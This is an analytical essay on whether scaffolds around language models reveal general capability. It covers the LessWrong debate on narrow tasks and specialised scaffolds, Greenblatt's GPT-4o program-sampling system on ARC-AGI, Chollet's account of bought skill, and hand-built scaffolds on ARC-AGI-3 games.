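# Narrow tasks, specialised scaffolds and the apparent generality of language-model systems

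## The objection, the reply and the two factors

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, a fragment at a time, using patterns it learned from an enormous body of writing. On its own it can only produce text, so it can't open a file, run a command or look up what it wrote last week. Developers add these abilities by writing ordinary software around the model. The software puts the task and a list of tools into the model's input and checks the output for a request, such as to run a command. It carries out the request, adds the result to the input and calls the model again, until the output marks the task as finished or the budget runs out. Everything around the model that lets it act (prompts, tools, memory and control code) is its scaffold. A model and a scaffold together make an agent.

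Many engineers call scaffolding a "harness". Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* distinguishes between the two terms, but its practical point applies to both: two products built on the same model can feel completely different to use because their developers made different choices about the software around it. AISafety.info, an introductory site on risks from AI, does not count changes to the model's internals, such as further training, as scaffolding. This exclusion matters here because the dispute concerns a model that stays the same while the software around it changes.

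Anyone who tests an agent therefore tests the model and its scaffold together, as Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out. *How good is your harness?* tried to estimate statistically how much each contributes to performance on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents. Choosing the best scaffold improved results about as much as choosing the best model.

The gains can be large, but sceptics hold that they appear only on narrow tasks for which someone has built a scaffold, and so reveal little about general ability. The reply is that narrow tasks and specialised scaffolds are separate, and that an agent that succeeded on tasks drawn at random from all human cognitive work would have shown general capability whether or not it used a scaffold.

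### The exchange on LessWrong

Both positions come from the comments under a June 2024 post on LessWrong, a forum that often discusses AI. In the post, *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, eggsyntax (2024) asked whether language models can do general reasoning, meaning careful step-by-step thought that also works in unfamiliar situations. The models of the time failed at some tasks that look easy for people, such as rearranging coloured blocks when the puzzle's wording was disguised. If the failure was fundamental and scaffolds couldn't overcome it, forecasts of human-level AI within a few years lost much of their support. eggsyntax was torn about scaffolds. Ryan Greenblatt had just got strong results on the ARC visual puzzles from the model GPT-4o with a Python interpreter, but AutoGPT and BabyAGI, scaffolds that many people had expected to turn language models into effective agents, had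 produced underwhelming results.

A commenter, Lao Mein, objected that too much scaffolding "can obfuscate a lack of general capability", and gave the example of the Egyptian army in the October 1973 war with Israel. By Lao Mein's account, which is admittedly a massive simplification, the army drilled its units exhaustively before the war in a script of movements. This spared officers on the ground the hardest part of their job, which was making complicated decisions on the fly and communicating them to other units while keeping the overall plan intact. As long as everyone followed the script, units covered each other, no big holes opened in the defences, and the army could fight as if it had a competent officer corps. Once the script ran out, the army began to lose cohesion and became more and more vulnerable to Israeli counterattacks.

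A developer can script a language model's work, as the Egyptian planners did for their officers. By itself, a model that is 90% reliable makes a worker somewhat more productive. With a script for every task and subtask, it can do paid work as an agent, but only within the limits of the script, and each new kind of task needs more scaffolding. Lao Mein then supposes a job Y that consists of subtasks A and B (perhaps coding and debugging), and a model that is very good at A and hopeless at B. The developer picks out the cases of Y in which B is easy, builds a pipeline that breaks them into simpler pieces with a prompt for each, runs many attempts, and passes whatever remains unsolved to people. The business now earns money from Y even though the model still can't do B. Lao Mein adds that the same arrangement would probably work with weak human programmers, but that they cost far more than a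 model.

Lao Mein then suggests that the hard part of the problem may sometimes be building the scaffold rather than the work the model does within it. On this view, much economically valuable intelligence is the ability to build such a scaffold implicitly, as one goes along, which many people would call agency.

Greenblatt replied by asking what would happen if the tasks were "randomly selected pieces of cognitive labor" from everything that people do with their minds. He read the objection as mostly aimed at narrow sets of tasks with scaffolds heavily specialised to them. He conceded that narrowness and the amount of scaffolding may correlate in practice, but said they don't have to. He thought it likely false that a large scaffold would be useless across very diverse tasks, and gave the example of Neovim, a text editor that he finds useful for a very broad range of work. His other example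 was eyes, which can be regarded as a scaffold for the brain because they are attached to it and add abilities. Without them, he would be notably worse at his job. He agreed that a smart general agent should be able to build its own scaffold, and noted that the finished system might still use a lot of tools.

These examples show that a scaffold can be large without being specialised. Neovim, for instance, is a substantial piece of software that contains nothing about the subject of the document its user is editing. But an editor is a poor comparison for a scaffold that supplies subtask B, because it helps somebody who already knows what to write. Lao Mein had raised a worry about reach (whether the success stops where the script stops) and a worry about credit (whether the model or the developer did the hard part). Random sampling addresses only reach.

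How much the leftover worry matters depends on whether one wants to know about the agent or the model. If a piece of software that nobody had adapted to the task supplied B for every kind of work, the agent as a whole would be general, whatever one thought of the model inside it. That is enough for somebody who cares about what agents will do to the economy, or to anything else. Somebody who wants to know about the model can swap in a weaker one and keep the scaffold. If the score holds up, it came from the scaffold.

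eggsyntax thanked Lao Mein for the army example, agreed that success of that kind wouldn't be good evidence of general reasoning, and explained that the post had meant mainly general-purpose scaffolding and not the task-specific sort. This settles less than it seems to. Elsewhere in the post eggsyntax had suggested giving models access to classical planners such as STRIPS, a decades-old method for working out sequences of actions. A planner of that kind serves any problem that one can write as states and permitted moves, and is of no use for drafting a letter. Whether it counts as general-purpose depends on the tasks one has in mind.

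### Breadth, amount and specificity

Narrowness, the amount of scaffolding and how specialised the scaffolding is to the task are three separate factors. The commenters treated the last two as one and switched between them.

Breadth is a property of the task distribution, meaning the collection of tasks that testers draw from and the weight each kind receives. A distribution can range from one game to all human cognitive work. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, which has five degrees of generality for agents: a single task, a family of related tasks such as board games, several different domains, most human cognitive domains, and all of them. Greenblatt's hypothetical agent would need at least the fourth degree.

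Amount and specificity are separate properties of a scaffold. Amount is how much code, how many tools and how many calls to the model it uses. Specificity concerns its content. A task-specific scaffold contains procedures, tools or advice that its developer chose for one kind of task. A general-purpose scaffold, such as a command shell, a file system and a generic notebook for memory, stays the same from one kind of task to another. A large scaffold can still be general, as with a web browser that has millions of lines of code and works for almost any subject, while a one-line hint that gives away a puzzle's rule is useless for anything else.

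The amount of scaffolding affects cost but is mostly irrelevant to the dispute, because Lao Mein objects to the use of a script, however short. The two remaining factors, breadth and specificity, give four combinations.

| | Task-specific scaffold | General-purpose scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow tasks** | A search program built for one problem in mathematics | An agent with only a shell and a file system, tested only on bugs in Python code |
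| **Broad tasks** | An office agent with a separate hand-written workflow for each of several hundred kinds of job | One agent with a shell, a browser and a notebook, given jobs drawn at random from all kinds of work |

AISafety.info describes a real counterpart to the search program called FunSearch, a scaffold in which a language model generated new solutions to the cap set problem, the problem of how many points one can choose from a certain kind of grid with no three in a line. The solutions beat the best that people had found. Lao Mein's objection applies fully here, because this success gives no reason to think the agent could do a tax return. The Python agent's developers, by contrast, gave it no script, so its success is evidence of the model's own ability, but the test is too narrow to show how far that success extends.

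The office agent with hundreds of workflows is a difficult case for Greenblatt's reply. It could pass the test he proposed by doing well on a random sample of today's office jobs, yet each workflow is an Egyptian script, and the first job outside the collection will stop it. Generality, as the sceptics mean it, is how widely a system succeeds across different kinds of task without new work by its developers. Random sampling measures this only if the sample contains held-out tasks, which the developers did not see while building the scaffold. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, called for much the same in agent tests generally. They distinguished four levels of generality, argued that each needs a different kind of held-out sample, and warned that without one developers take shortcuts, sometimes unintentionally.

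### Scoring a model with a scaffold

Some notation makes the disagreement easier to handle. Let *m* be the model, *h* the scaffold and *D* the task distribution. Agents vary from one attempt to the next, so each task has a probability of success and not a fixed result. The score is the expected success of *m* with *h* on a task drawn from *D*. If *D* contains several types of task, type *k* has weight *w*ₖ (the weights add up to 1), and *p*ₖ is the average chance of success on that type, then

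S(*m*, *h*, *D*) = Σₖ *w*ₖ · *p*ₖ(*m*, *h*)

The scaffold gain is the score with the scaffold minus the score of the same model with a minimal scaffold *h*₀, on the same tasks:

G = S(*m*, *h*, *D*) − S(*m*, *h*₀, *D*)

Suppose a scaffold adds 60 percentage points on one type of task and nothing on any other. If testers draw only from that type, they measure a 60-point gain and the scaffold looks like a breakthrough. If that type makes up 2% of all work, a test representative of all work would show a gain of 0.02 × 60 = 1.2 points. A second scaffold that adds 5 points on every type of task gains 5 points on either test. The specialised scaffold's gain is therefore twelve times as large as the second scaffold's on the narrow test, but only about a quarter as large on the broad one.

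The specialised scaffold would catch up if its task type made up 5/60 of all work, or a little over 8%. Its developers could also build more scaffolds. Five of the same quality, each for a different 2% of work, would together gain 6 points, enough to match the office agent, but would take five rounds of engineering. These figures assume that a specialised scaffold does no harm outside its speciality. If its instructions lowered the model's score by 2 points on the other 98% of work, the overall result would be a loss of about 0.8 points.

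Under this definition, the gain depends on the model and the minimal scaffold as well as the scaffold being tested. *How good is your harness?* found that some scaffolds suit some models better than others, so a gain measured with one model may not carry over to another. The minimal scaffold matters because a model without access to files scores zero on "correct the error in this spreadsheet" however intelligent it is, and part of any gain over that baseline comes merely from giving it access.

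The formula also exposes a weakness in the random-sampling test that held-out tasks don't remove. A commenter under *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality*, another LessWrong post, argued that "limited generality can cover arbitrarily huge portions of task space", and that people hardly ever generalise to anything truly new. If wholly novel problems make up 1% of human work, an agent that fails all of them loses one percentage point. It could outperform most people at most jobs and still lack the ability sceptics care about most. The commenter took this as a reason to expect powerful agents sooner, since they needn't be fully general to be useful, but thought AI would have to solve totally novel problems before it could outmatch people in every way. A high score on randomly drawn work would be strong evidence of wide competence but weaker evidence about the rare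 cases.

### Why the two factors tend to go together

Greenblatt's concession deserves more attention than he gave it. Narrow tasks and specialised scaffolds do occur together, and there are ordinary reasons to expect this.

Money is the most obvious factor, because adapting an agent to a task is a one-time cost that its owner recovers only through repeated use. Kapoor and colleagues measured this on HotPotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from several Wikipedia pages. They tuned the prompts and examples to reduce running costs, and cut the cost per question by 53% with GPT-3.5 and by 41% with Llama-3-70B, at similar accuracy. With the cost of tuning included, the new versions became cheaper overall than the default ones after 1,350 questions. A company with millions of similar queries would soon recover that cost, but someone with a job that comes up twice a year never would,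 so developers build task-specific scaffolds where there is a lot of similar work.

Automatic checking has a similar effect. Suppose an agent succeeds on 75% of attempts, and that attempts are independent. If a program can recognise a correct answer, the scaffold can retry after each failure, and the chance of at least one success in three attempts is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. Without a check, the scaffold has no way to select the correct attempt, and repetition leaves the figure at 75%. Most office work lacks the test cases that programming contests provide. Kapoor and colleagues cite AlphaCode, a system for contest problems, whose success rate rose from close to 0% to over 15% with a thousand retries and to over 30% with a million. They also tested elaborate coding agents of 2024 on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. A crude strategy of retrying with slightly more randomness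 each time did as well as the best of them, so some of the apparent benefit of scaffold design came from testing answers and retrying. One of the elaborate agents cost over 50 times as much to run as the crude strategy.

Another factor is the developers' own knowledge. They have to understand how to do a task before they can write a script for it, and people understand some tasks far better than others. Lao Mein's worry about credit is strongest here, because the model no longer needs to work out whatever the developers know and write down.

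Breadth itself may lower performance. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) ran ten models first in settings designed for one domain and then as general agents. Most lost between 10% and 30% of their score on average, but Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than 60% in the reasoning domain, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost only 7% on average. Because the loss varies so much between models, it looks more like a weakness of particular models than a general effect of broad tasks, and it may well shrink as models improve.

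None of these reasons makes the link necessary. General-purpose scaffolds exist, and they raise scores. AISafety.info reports that one simple scaffold can cut error rates by half or more in many types of task, and that a simple scaffold captures most of the value for most applications. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) describes how Bandel and colleagues compared five agent designs and five models on six benchmarks, without tailoring the designs to any one benchmark. Among the closed-source models, the choice of model explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of design. But the design still made a real difference when the model was held fixed, which is hard to explain if scaffolds help only by containing answers to particular tasks.

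The economic reason for the link is also the one most likely to weaken, because it assumes that a human developer pays for each new scaffold. Lao Mein and Greenblatt agreed that a capable agent ought to build its own. An agent that writes a script for an unfamiliar job and then discards it has both a specialised scaffold and broad reach.

### How eggsyntax's view changed

In June 2024 eggsyntax estimated a 65% chance that the current kind of model, with scaffolds and tools, would improve enough to do original AI research. Five months later, *LLMs Look Increasingly Like General Reasoners* (2024) raised the estimate to 80%, mainly because of a new model rather than better scaffolds. OpenAI had released o1-preview, which reasons at length before it answers. It solved 97.8% of the ordinary block puzzles and 52.8% of the disguised versions, compared with earlier bests of 57.6% and 4.3% respectively.

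A commenter on the update revived a version of Lao Mein's point, suggesting that much of the intelligence of a future human-level system could be in the scaffold, and that the scaffold might be harder to build than the language-based reasoning. eggsyntax replied that claims about what language models would never do had repeatedly been wrong, and asked for specific predictions. The commenter offered several, including that original machine-learning research would need either a new architecture or compound systems in which the language model played a smaller part. eggsyntax accepted this prediction as a fair test, agreeing that the commenter's view would gain support if systems centred on language models proved unable to do novel research.

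By December 2025, in a review added beneath *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux*, eggsyntax judged that essentially all the sceptical evidence that had seemed most compelling in the original post had stopped holding for leading models within four months. Some uncertainty remained. In eggsyntax's experiments, models could work out the rules of invented scientific domains, but only up to a certain complexity and not reliably. The introduction to the series, *General Reasoning in LLMs*, calls the question "answered to my satisfaction". It gives an 85% chance that language models will contribute meaningfully to AI research if progress continues as expected, and an 80% chance that they will match the vast majority of people on the vast majority of cognitive tasks. The last standard is close to Greenblatt's because it counts tasks and doesn't limit the tools models can use.

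## GPT-4o and sampled programs on ARC puzzles, 2024

Greenblatt had just published his ARC result when he answered Lao Mein. GPT-4o is now several generations old, and current models solve the same puzzles without any of the software he built around it. The case is still useful because Greenblatt described his scaffold in detail and measured how much several of its parts added.

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. The same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every cell of the answer right. In one puzzle, a light-blue rectangle covers part of a nearly symmetrical pattern, and the answer is the covered part. Grids can have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours.

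Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) explain in *ARC Prize 2024* that every puzzle follows a different logic, so that nobody should be able to prepare for one in advance. Solvers need only ideas that children usually have before age four, such as what counts as an object. The original collection, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 puzzles: 400 easy ones for training, 400 harder ones for public evaluation, and two hidden sets of 100. The organisers test commercial models on one of the hidden sets, which they call semi-private because the puzzles pass through the companies' servers.

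### How the system worked

In Greenblatt's *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024), GPT-4o writes thousands of short Python programs for each puzzle, each a guess at the rule. The scaffold runs them on the example pairs and keeps those that get every example right.

GPT-4o was terrible at reading grids from images. It couldn't extract the colours from a grid larger than 12 by 12, and was quite bad even at 8 by 8. Greenblatt therefore supplied each grid as text as well as an image. For puzzles in which the output is the same size as the input, the text gave every cell a spreadsheet-style coordinate such as B3, and listed which cells of the same colour touched each other and so formed a shape. It also repeated each shape as if it were in the top corner, to make shapes easier to compare. Some prompts also listed the cells that changed colour between input and output.

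The prompt also contained several puzzles with solutions that Greenblatt had written by hand, reasoning step by step from the grids to the rule and then to the code. He wrote one set of examples for puzzles in which the grid changes size and another for the rest. A prompt was usually about 30,000 tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process).

GPT-4o wrote about 5,000 programs per puzzle from several versions of this prompt. If few or none of them passed all the examples, the scaffold chose the 12 whose outputs were closest to the correct grids. It showed GPT-4o each program's output and prompted it for a corrected version, about 3,000 times in all, with more attempts for the more promising programs. Finally, the scaffold applied the programs that passed all the examples to the new grid. It discarded any answer identical to the input, because no ARC puzzle has such an answer,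 and submitted the three most common of the rest.

### What each part added

The system solved 50% of a random sample of 100 public evaluation puzzles, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. On 100 of the easier training puzzles, where people average 85%, it solved 72%. Greenblatt had kept both samples apart from the puzzles he used for tuning. The work took him about six days and cost around $40,000 in GPT-4o fees.

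| Version | Programs per puzzle | Score on public evaluation puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| First prompt, with plain text grids | 1,024 | 25% |
| Second prompt, with coordinates, shapes and separate examples by grid size | 1,024 | 27% |
| Last prompt, which also lists changed cells | 1,024 | 30% |
| Last prompt | 2,048 | 34% |
| All prompts pooled | 5,120 | 37% |
| All prompts pooled, plus revision | about 8,160 | 50% |

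Better prompts added five points at the same number of programs. Getting that gain by sampling alone would have taken many more programs, because each doubling added only about three points. Greenblatt estimated that the first prompt would have needed around 43,000 programs per puzzle to reach 37%, about ten times as many as the last prompt. Revision helped even more. Without it, the last prompt would have needed some 100,000 programs to reach 50%, and the first prompt 1.5 million. These figures are rough because they extend a fitted line well beyond the data.

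The organisers then ran the system on the semi-private set. It scored 43% there and 42% on the public evaluation set. GPT-4o with a plain prompt scored 5% and 9%, so the scaffold added 38 points on the semi-private set and 33 on the public one. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that the 43% result used 2,048 programs per puzzle. The close agreement between the system's two scores matters because the public puzzles were on GitHub and were probably in GPT-4o's training data. Commenters on Greenblatt's post pointed out that an earlier system had scored 54% on the public puzzles but only 37% on a hidden set, as one would expect from a system overfitted to the public ones.

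### Which parts were about ARC

The descriptions of shapes, the division by grid size, the worked examples and the ban on unchanged answers encode knowledge of ARC. The rest of the procedure (write many programs, run them, correct the near misses and take a vote) would work for any task that comes with examples a computer can check. It could find the rule for cleaning up a spreadsheet from a few rows cleaned by hand, but it would not help with a legal brief. The revision loop is itself general, but Greenblatt gave it ARC examples and a cell-by-cell comparison of grids.

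The table gives only a lower limit on how much the ARC knowledge contributed. Even the first prompt included handwritten worked examples, and Greenblatt didn't report a run that combined thousands of samples with a generic prompt. The jump from GPT-4o's 9% to the first prompt's 25% therefore combines the effects of his examples and of making 1,024 attempts. He thought that sorting the puzzles into many more categories, each with its own prompts and tools, would probably help, but noted that this "somewhat defeats the point of ARC-AGI".

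### Chollet on bought skill

François Chollet, who created ARC, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that a system's score on a known task can rise without the system getting any better at handling something new. Developers can raise the score by building in their own knowledge, as with the chess computer Deep Blue. If an engineer works out the answer to an IQ-test question and writes it down as a program, Chollet wrote, "the only intelligence at work here is the engineer's". Developers can also add training data until it covers nearly every situation the system will meet.

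Chollet distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. System-centric generalisation is the ability to handle situations the system has not met before. Developer-aware generalisation is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before. A program full of hand-written rules can look impressive by the first standard, which doesn't account for what the developer put in.

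His formal definition of intelligence charges a system for this help. Leaving aside how much one values each task, a task contributes roughly

skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

and the system's intelligence is the average over some chosen range of tasks. Priors are the share of the information in a good solution that the system contains at the start, on a scale from 0 to 1. Experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning, measured against the same solution. Suppose two systems reach equal skill on equally difficult tasks, each with experience of 0.1, but one starts with priors of 0.2 and the other with 0.8. The denominators are 0.3 and 0.9, so the first system counts as three times as intelligent despite the identical scores. Chollet concedes that fully quantifying prior knowledge is generally impractical, and nobody has done so for GPT-4o and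 Greenblatt's prompts. The formula explains why the score is insufficient but doesn't supply a better number.

Greenblatt's system does fairly well on individual puzzles by the developer-aware standard. He hadn't tuned it on the puzzles he reported results for, and GPT-4o had to find a different rule for each one. Lao Mein's Egyptian units did less well once they had no more script to follow. But Greenblatt knew the format thoroughly and had practised on other puzzles from the same collection. The held-out puzzles were all the same kind of task, so his test can't show how the system would handle anything other than coloured grids.

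### The argument over credit

Several commenters objected along these lines. One called the result the work of "a human-AI system", in which Greenblatt had done some of the thinking through his prompts. Another said a person had studied the benchmark and devised a method that handed part of the work to GPT-4o. Greenblatt replied that most of his effort had gone into making up for GPT-4o's poor vision and writing examples. He added that nobody talks about people this way, since we still credit mechanical engineers with their work even though they depend on schools and design software.

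The sceptics could also point to a 2020 contest whose entries, Chollet and colleagues report, had together solved 49% of the private puzzles by brute-force search through possible programs, so a score near 50% doesn't require a language model. Greenblatt replied that choosing the best of 6,000 random Python programs would not work, so GPT-4o's guesses must already have been close to the rule. He took this as evidence that the model learned something from the examples it was given, which Chollet had denied language models do. But Chollet had also suggested in 2019 that a neural network guiding a search through programs could solve ARC, and Greenblatt's system fits that description, so both could claim some support from the result.

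Greenblatt thought ARC was probably a poor guide to general intelligence, and he did not present his result as proof of generality. He also warned that effort spent on raising ARC scores might not transfer to more realistic tasks.

### Later models and Poetiq

Six months later, a model beat Greenblatt's score without his scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set with six samples per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. In June, eggsyntax had given language models alone only a 10% chance of reaching 85% before hybrids like Greenblatt's. However, OpenAI had trained this o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles, which is the second way of buying skill that Chollet describes.

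Prices then fell quickly. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) lists Grok 4 Fast at 48.5% for about three cents a puzzle, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 93% for $1.88. Under ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy*, models answer these puzzles directly with a grid, without an agent scaffold and, by default, without code execution.

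Training data may explain part of the rise. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize (2025) noticed that the model's reasoning correctly used ARC's numbering of colours, although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor colours. The organisers believe that familiarity with ARC data helps recent models, but can't say by how much.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but used rules with more steps and made brute-force search harder. Scaffolds became useful again. The start-up Poetiq built one that has a model write code for each puzzle, runs and checks the code, fixes errors and combines several independent runs (The Decoder, *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization*, 2025). This is close to Greenblatt's method. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026) verified that it raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54%, while the cost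 per puzzle rose from $0.81 to $31. Poetiq reported comparable gains with Claude Opus 4.5.

Chollet and colleagues describe the refinement scaffolds they had seen as domain-specific. Poetiq agrees that its ARC solver is domain-specific but says the larger system behind it is for general use, which can't be tested with an ARC score. According to Vahdati and colleagues, Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $13.62 a puzzle by early 2026, so a model had again overtaken the verified scaffold result.

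### Ability drawn out or supplied

The later scores show that developers can train into a model what a scaffold once had to provide. They don't establish that GPT-4o had the ability all along and that Greenblatt merely drew it out, because they come from different models with different training. Chollet suggests, in what he labels speculation, that o3 searches through possible chains of reasoning much as Greenblatt's system searched through programs.

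The 2024 system provides better evidence. GPT-4o wrote every correct program, so it could at least sometimes find the rule and code it. Suppose it writes a correct program for some puzzle once in a thousand attempts. A single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 2,048 independent attempts will include a success about 87% of the time. The scaffold makes use of this kind of ability, but the ability is weak, and repeated sampling might account for much of the gain.

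Other abilities came from outside the model. The text descriptions made up for visual ability that GPT-4o lacked, and the Python interpreter separated the rare good program from thousands of bad ones. The scaffold probably also drew out GPT-4o's own unreliable ability to guess rules. How much the handwritten examples improved the guesses is unknown, because the run that would show this is missing.

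ARC's tasks would still be narrow even if a model scored perfectly without a scaffold. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) describes the risk that ARC measures aptitude for one class of puzzle rather than general intelligence. Removing the scaffold resolves the part of Lao Mein's worry about credit that concerns the scaffold's developer, but testing whether the ability extends beyond these puzzles requires different tasks. ARC's organisers took a step in that direction with ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the fixed grids with interactive games.

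## Hand-built scaffolds on known and unseen ARC-AGI-3 games

An ARC-AGI-3 player starts with a grid of coloured cells, a few buttons and no instructions, and has to find out what the buttons do, what counts as winning and how to win. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) introduced three of the games, and the full benchmark followed in March 2026. Before the full launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build scaffolds for the three preview games, then ran those scaffolds on games the researchers had never seen. This is nearly a direct test of Lao Mein's claim that systems succeed only on what their scripts cover.

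### The games and the three sets

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a 64-by-64 grid, where each cell has one of 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing changes until the player acts. Each game has at least six levels. The first is a tutorial so easy that random play sometimes completes it, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols.

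The designers also wanted the games to differ from one another. To test this, they checked whether one program could solve two games while being at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. For example, if each game needs 100 lines of code by itself and one 100-line program solves both, the games are probably too similar. A solution to one game should therefore be of little use in another. But the games share a grid, a set of controls and a level structure, so a developer can prepare for the format without knowing any particular game.

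About ten members of the public tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize kept only those that at least two people solved completely at first sight. This left 135 games in three sets. Anyone can play the 25 public ones. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 semi-private games and keeps another 55 fully private for its competition.

ARC Prize has contradicted itself about the relative difficulty of these sets. In *ARC-AGI-3*, it called the public set "materially easier than the private set" and said the hidden games deliberately used different mechanics. Its later testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones, where it expects higher scores. The policy doesn't explain the reversal, so readers can't use the sets' relative difficulty to judge whether a public score overstates or understates a system's ability.

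### How the scoring works

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* compares the number of moves an agent makes with the number people need. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent completes it in *a* actions, the level score is

min((*h* / *a*)², 1.15)

If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent completes the level in 20, it scores (10/20)² = 25%. The baseline is the upper median action count among first-time players who completed the level. At launch, ARC Prize used the second-best player's count, a stricter standard, and capped level scores at 100% instead of 115%.

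Later levels count for more. In a six-level game, the first level has a weight of 1 and the last a weight of 6, so they make up 1/21 and 6/21 of the game's score. An agent that completes only the first five levels can't score more than 15/21, or about 71%, however quickly it plays. The final score is the average over all games.

Only moves in the game count as actions. Reasoning and tool calls don't, which favours a scaffold that lets the model work out its moves in code before making them. Official tests stop an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. Any level completed within that limit scores at least about 4%, so a total below 1% means an agent completed very little. Of the models tested at launch, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the semi-private set, with 0.50% in the April 2026 version of the paper.

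### Two kinds of overfitting and the ban on scaffolds

ARC Prize obtained these launch scores with only a minimal hand-built scaffold. It told the model in a short prompt that it was playing a game and should win, and its software carried each reply over to the next turn. ARC Prize gave the model no tools, though it couldn't prevent companies from running their own tools behind their APIs.

ARC Prize banned anything more to prevent what *ARC-AGI-3* calls task-specific and domain-specific overfitting. Task-specific overfitting occurs when somebody builds or trains an agent with knowledge of the public games and then tests it on them. To show how far this can go, ARC Prize released a scaffold that replays recorded human moves and scores 100% on every public game. Lao Mein's worry about credit applies most clearly here, since replacing the model with a much weaker one would not lower the score.

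Domain-specific overfitting occurs when a developer prepares an agent for ARC-AGI-3 games in general, for example by training a model on many artificial lookalikes or writing strategies for this kind of game into the prompt. Such an agent could do well on hidden games without improving at any other kind of work. Testing on hidden games exposes the replay scaffold immediately, but it can't detect domain-specific overfitting because the hidden games belong to the same domain.

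According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Chollet defended the ban by arguing that ordinary people can solve the games without instructions or tools, so a truly general system shouldn't need special help either. This is a good reason to exclude strategies that a person wrote for the benchmark, but a weaker one to exclude a notebook or Python interpreter that an agent uses for everything. *momom2's shortform* compares the ban to refusing chain of thought, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. ARC Prize's own account of the history supports this objection, because chain of thought began as an outside scaffold around GPT-3 before OpenAI built the idea into o1. ARC Prize expects other general scaffolding ideas to be built into models too, and its test would then allow them.

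The original rule therefore allowed or barred tools partly based on where they ran. A model could use a Python interpreter that its maker had put behind the interface, but not one that a tester had added outside it. ARC Prize has since moved to two official test conditions, both of which give the model some help remembering earlier turns.

### The Duke scaffold on TR87 and BP35

ARC Prize supported the ban with an experiment. The hired researchers built what *ARC-AGI-3* calls general scaffolds, aimed at the three preview games, LS20, FT09 and VC33. A single frame has 4,096 cells, so a record of recent frames soon reaches the limit of how much text a model can take in at once. One of the scaffolds, built by a team at Duke University, let the model write and run Python code to search its past moves and pick out what it needed. It solved all three preview games in about as many actions as people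 take.

ARC Prize then ran the scaffolds on the full public set and reported that scores were sharply split between very high and very low. For example, Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of a game called TR87 without the scaffold and 97.1% with it, but scored 0.0% on BP35 both with and without it. ARC Prize concluded that the models weren't held back by their ability to read the frames, since the right strategy let them win with the same frames. It also concluded that specially engineered scaffolds are no use for measuring progress towards general intelligence, because their performance on games their developers had seen "does not translate to unseen environments".

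The examples don't support the second conclusion. The researchers had built their scaffolds on LS20, FT09 and VC33 and had no access to the rest of the public set at the time, so TR87 was as unseen as BP35. The Decoder described the 97.1% as a score on a known environment, which would fit ARC Prize's conclusion, but the paper's description of the experiment rules this out. If anything, the rise from zero to 97.1% on TR87 is an example of transfer, since the scaffold was built on three other games.

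ARC Prize may have had better evidence for its conclusion, but the paper doesn't give average scores on the three known games and the 22 others, which would have shown whether performance fell. Two hand-picked examples can't replace these averages, because a scaffold could supply one success and one failure whether it succeeded on 21 of the 22 unseen games or on only one.

The two games also differ in difficulty. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, six of 12 people solved TR87 but only two of 14 solved BP35. Difficulty can't fully explain the zero, because the ten best players of BP35 all completed at least six of its nine levels, while Opus 4.6 made almost no progress. But it means the two scores could differ for reasons other than how closely each game resembles the ones the researchers had practised on.

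Luck may have contributed as well. *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the Duke team's later test of a successor to its scaffold, reports large differences between repeated runs of the same agent on the same game. ARC Prize gives one score for each combination of game and scaffold but doesn't say how many runs each score comes from.

The rise on TR87 shows that the scaffold can greatly improve the same model's performance on the same game, but it isn't enough for every game, as the result on BP35 shows. These two results don't establish how often the scaffold works.

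ARC Prize's first conclusion, about reading the frames, also needs qualifying, because TR87 shows only that the format was no barrier to a model that could use code. The Duke scaffold gave the model Python, and a program can locate a shape in a grid without the mistakes a model makes when it reads thousands of characters. In the successor's prompt, Fox and colleagues warn that reading whole boards directly "can introduce precision errors", and tell the model to analyse them with code. Reading the frames may therefore have been an obstacle that the scaffold removed, much as Greenblatt's text descriptions made up for GPT-4o's poor vision.

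BP35 was later at least partly solved too. Fox and colleagues ran the successor with a later Anthropic model, Fable 5, and averaged 97.4% across the 25 public games, counting the better result where they ran a game twice. No game can score above 100%, so BP35 must have scored at least about a third, even if the other 24 scores were perfect. Fable 5 came out after the public games, so its training may have included material about them. But the result makes it unlikely that BP35 needs a script written for that game.

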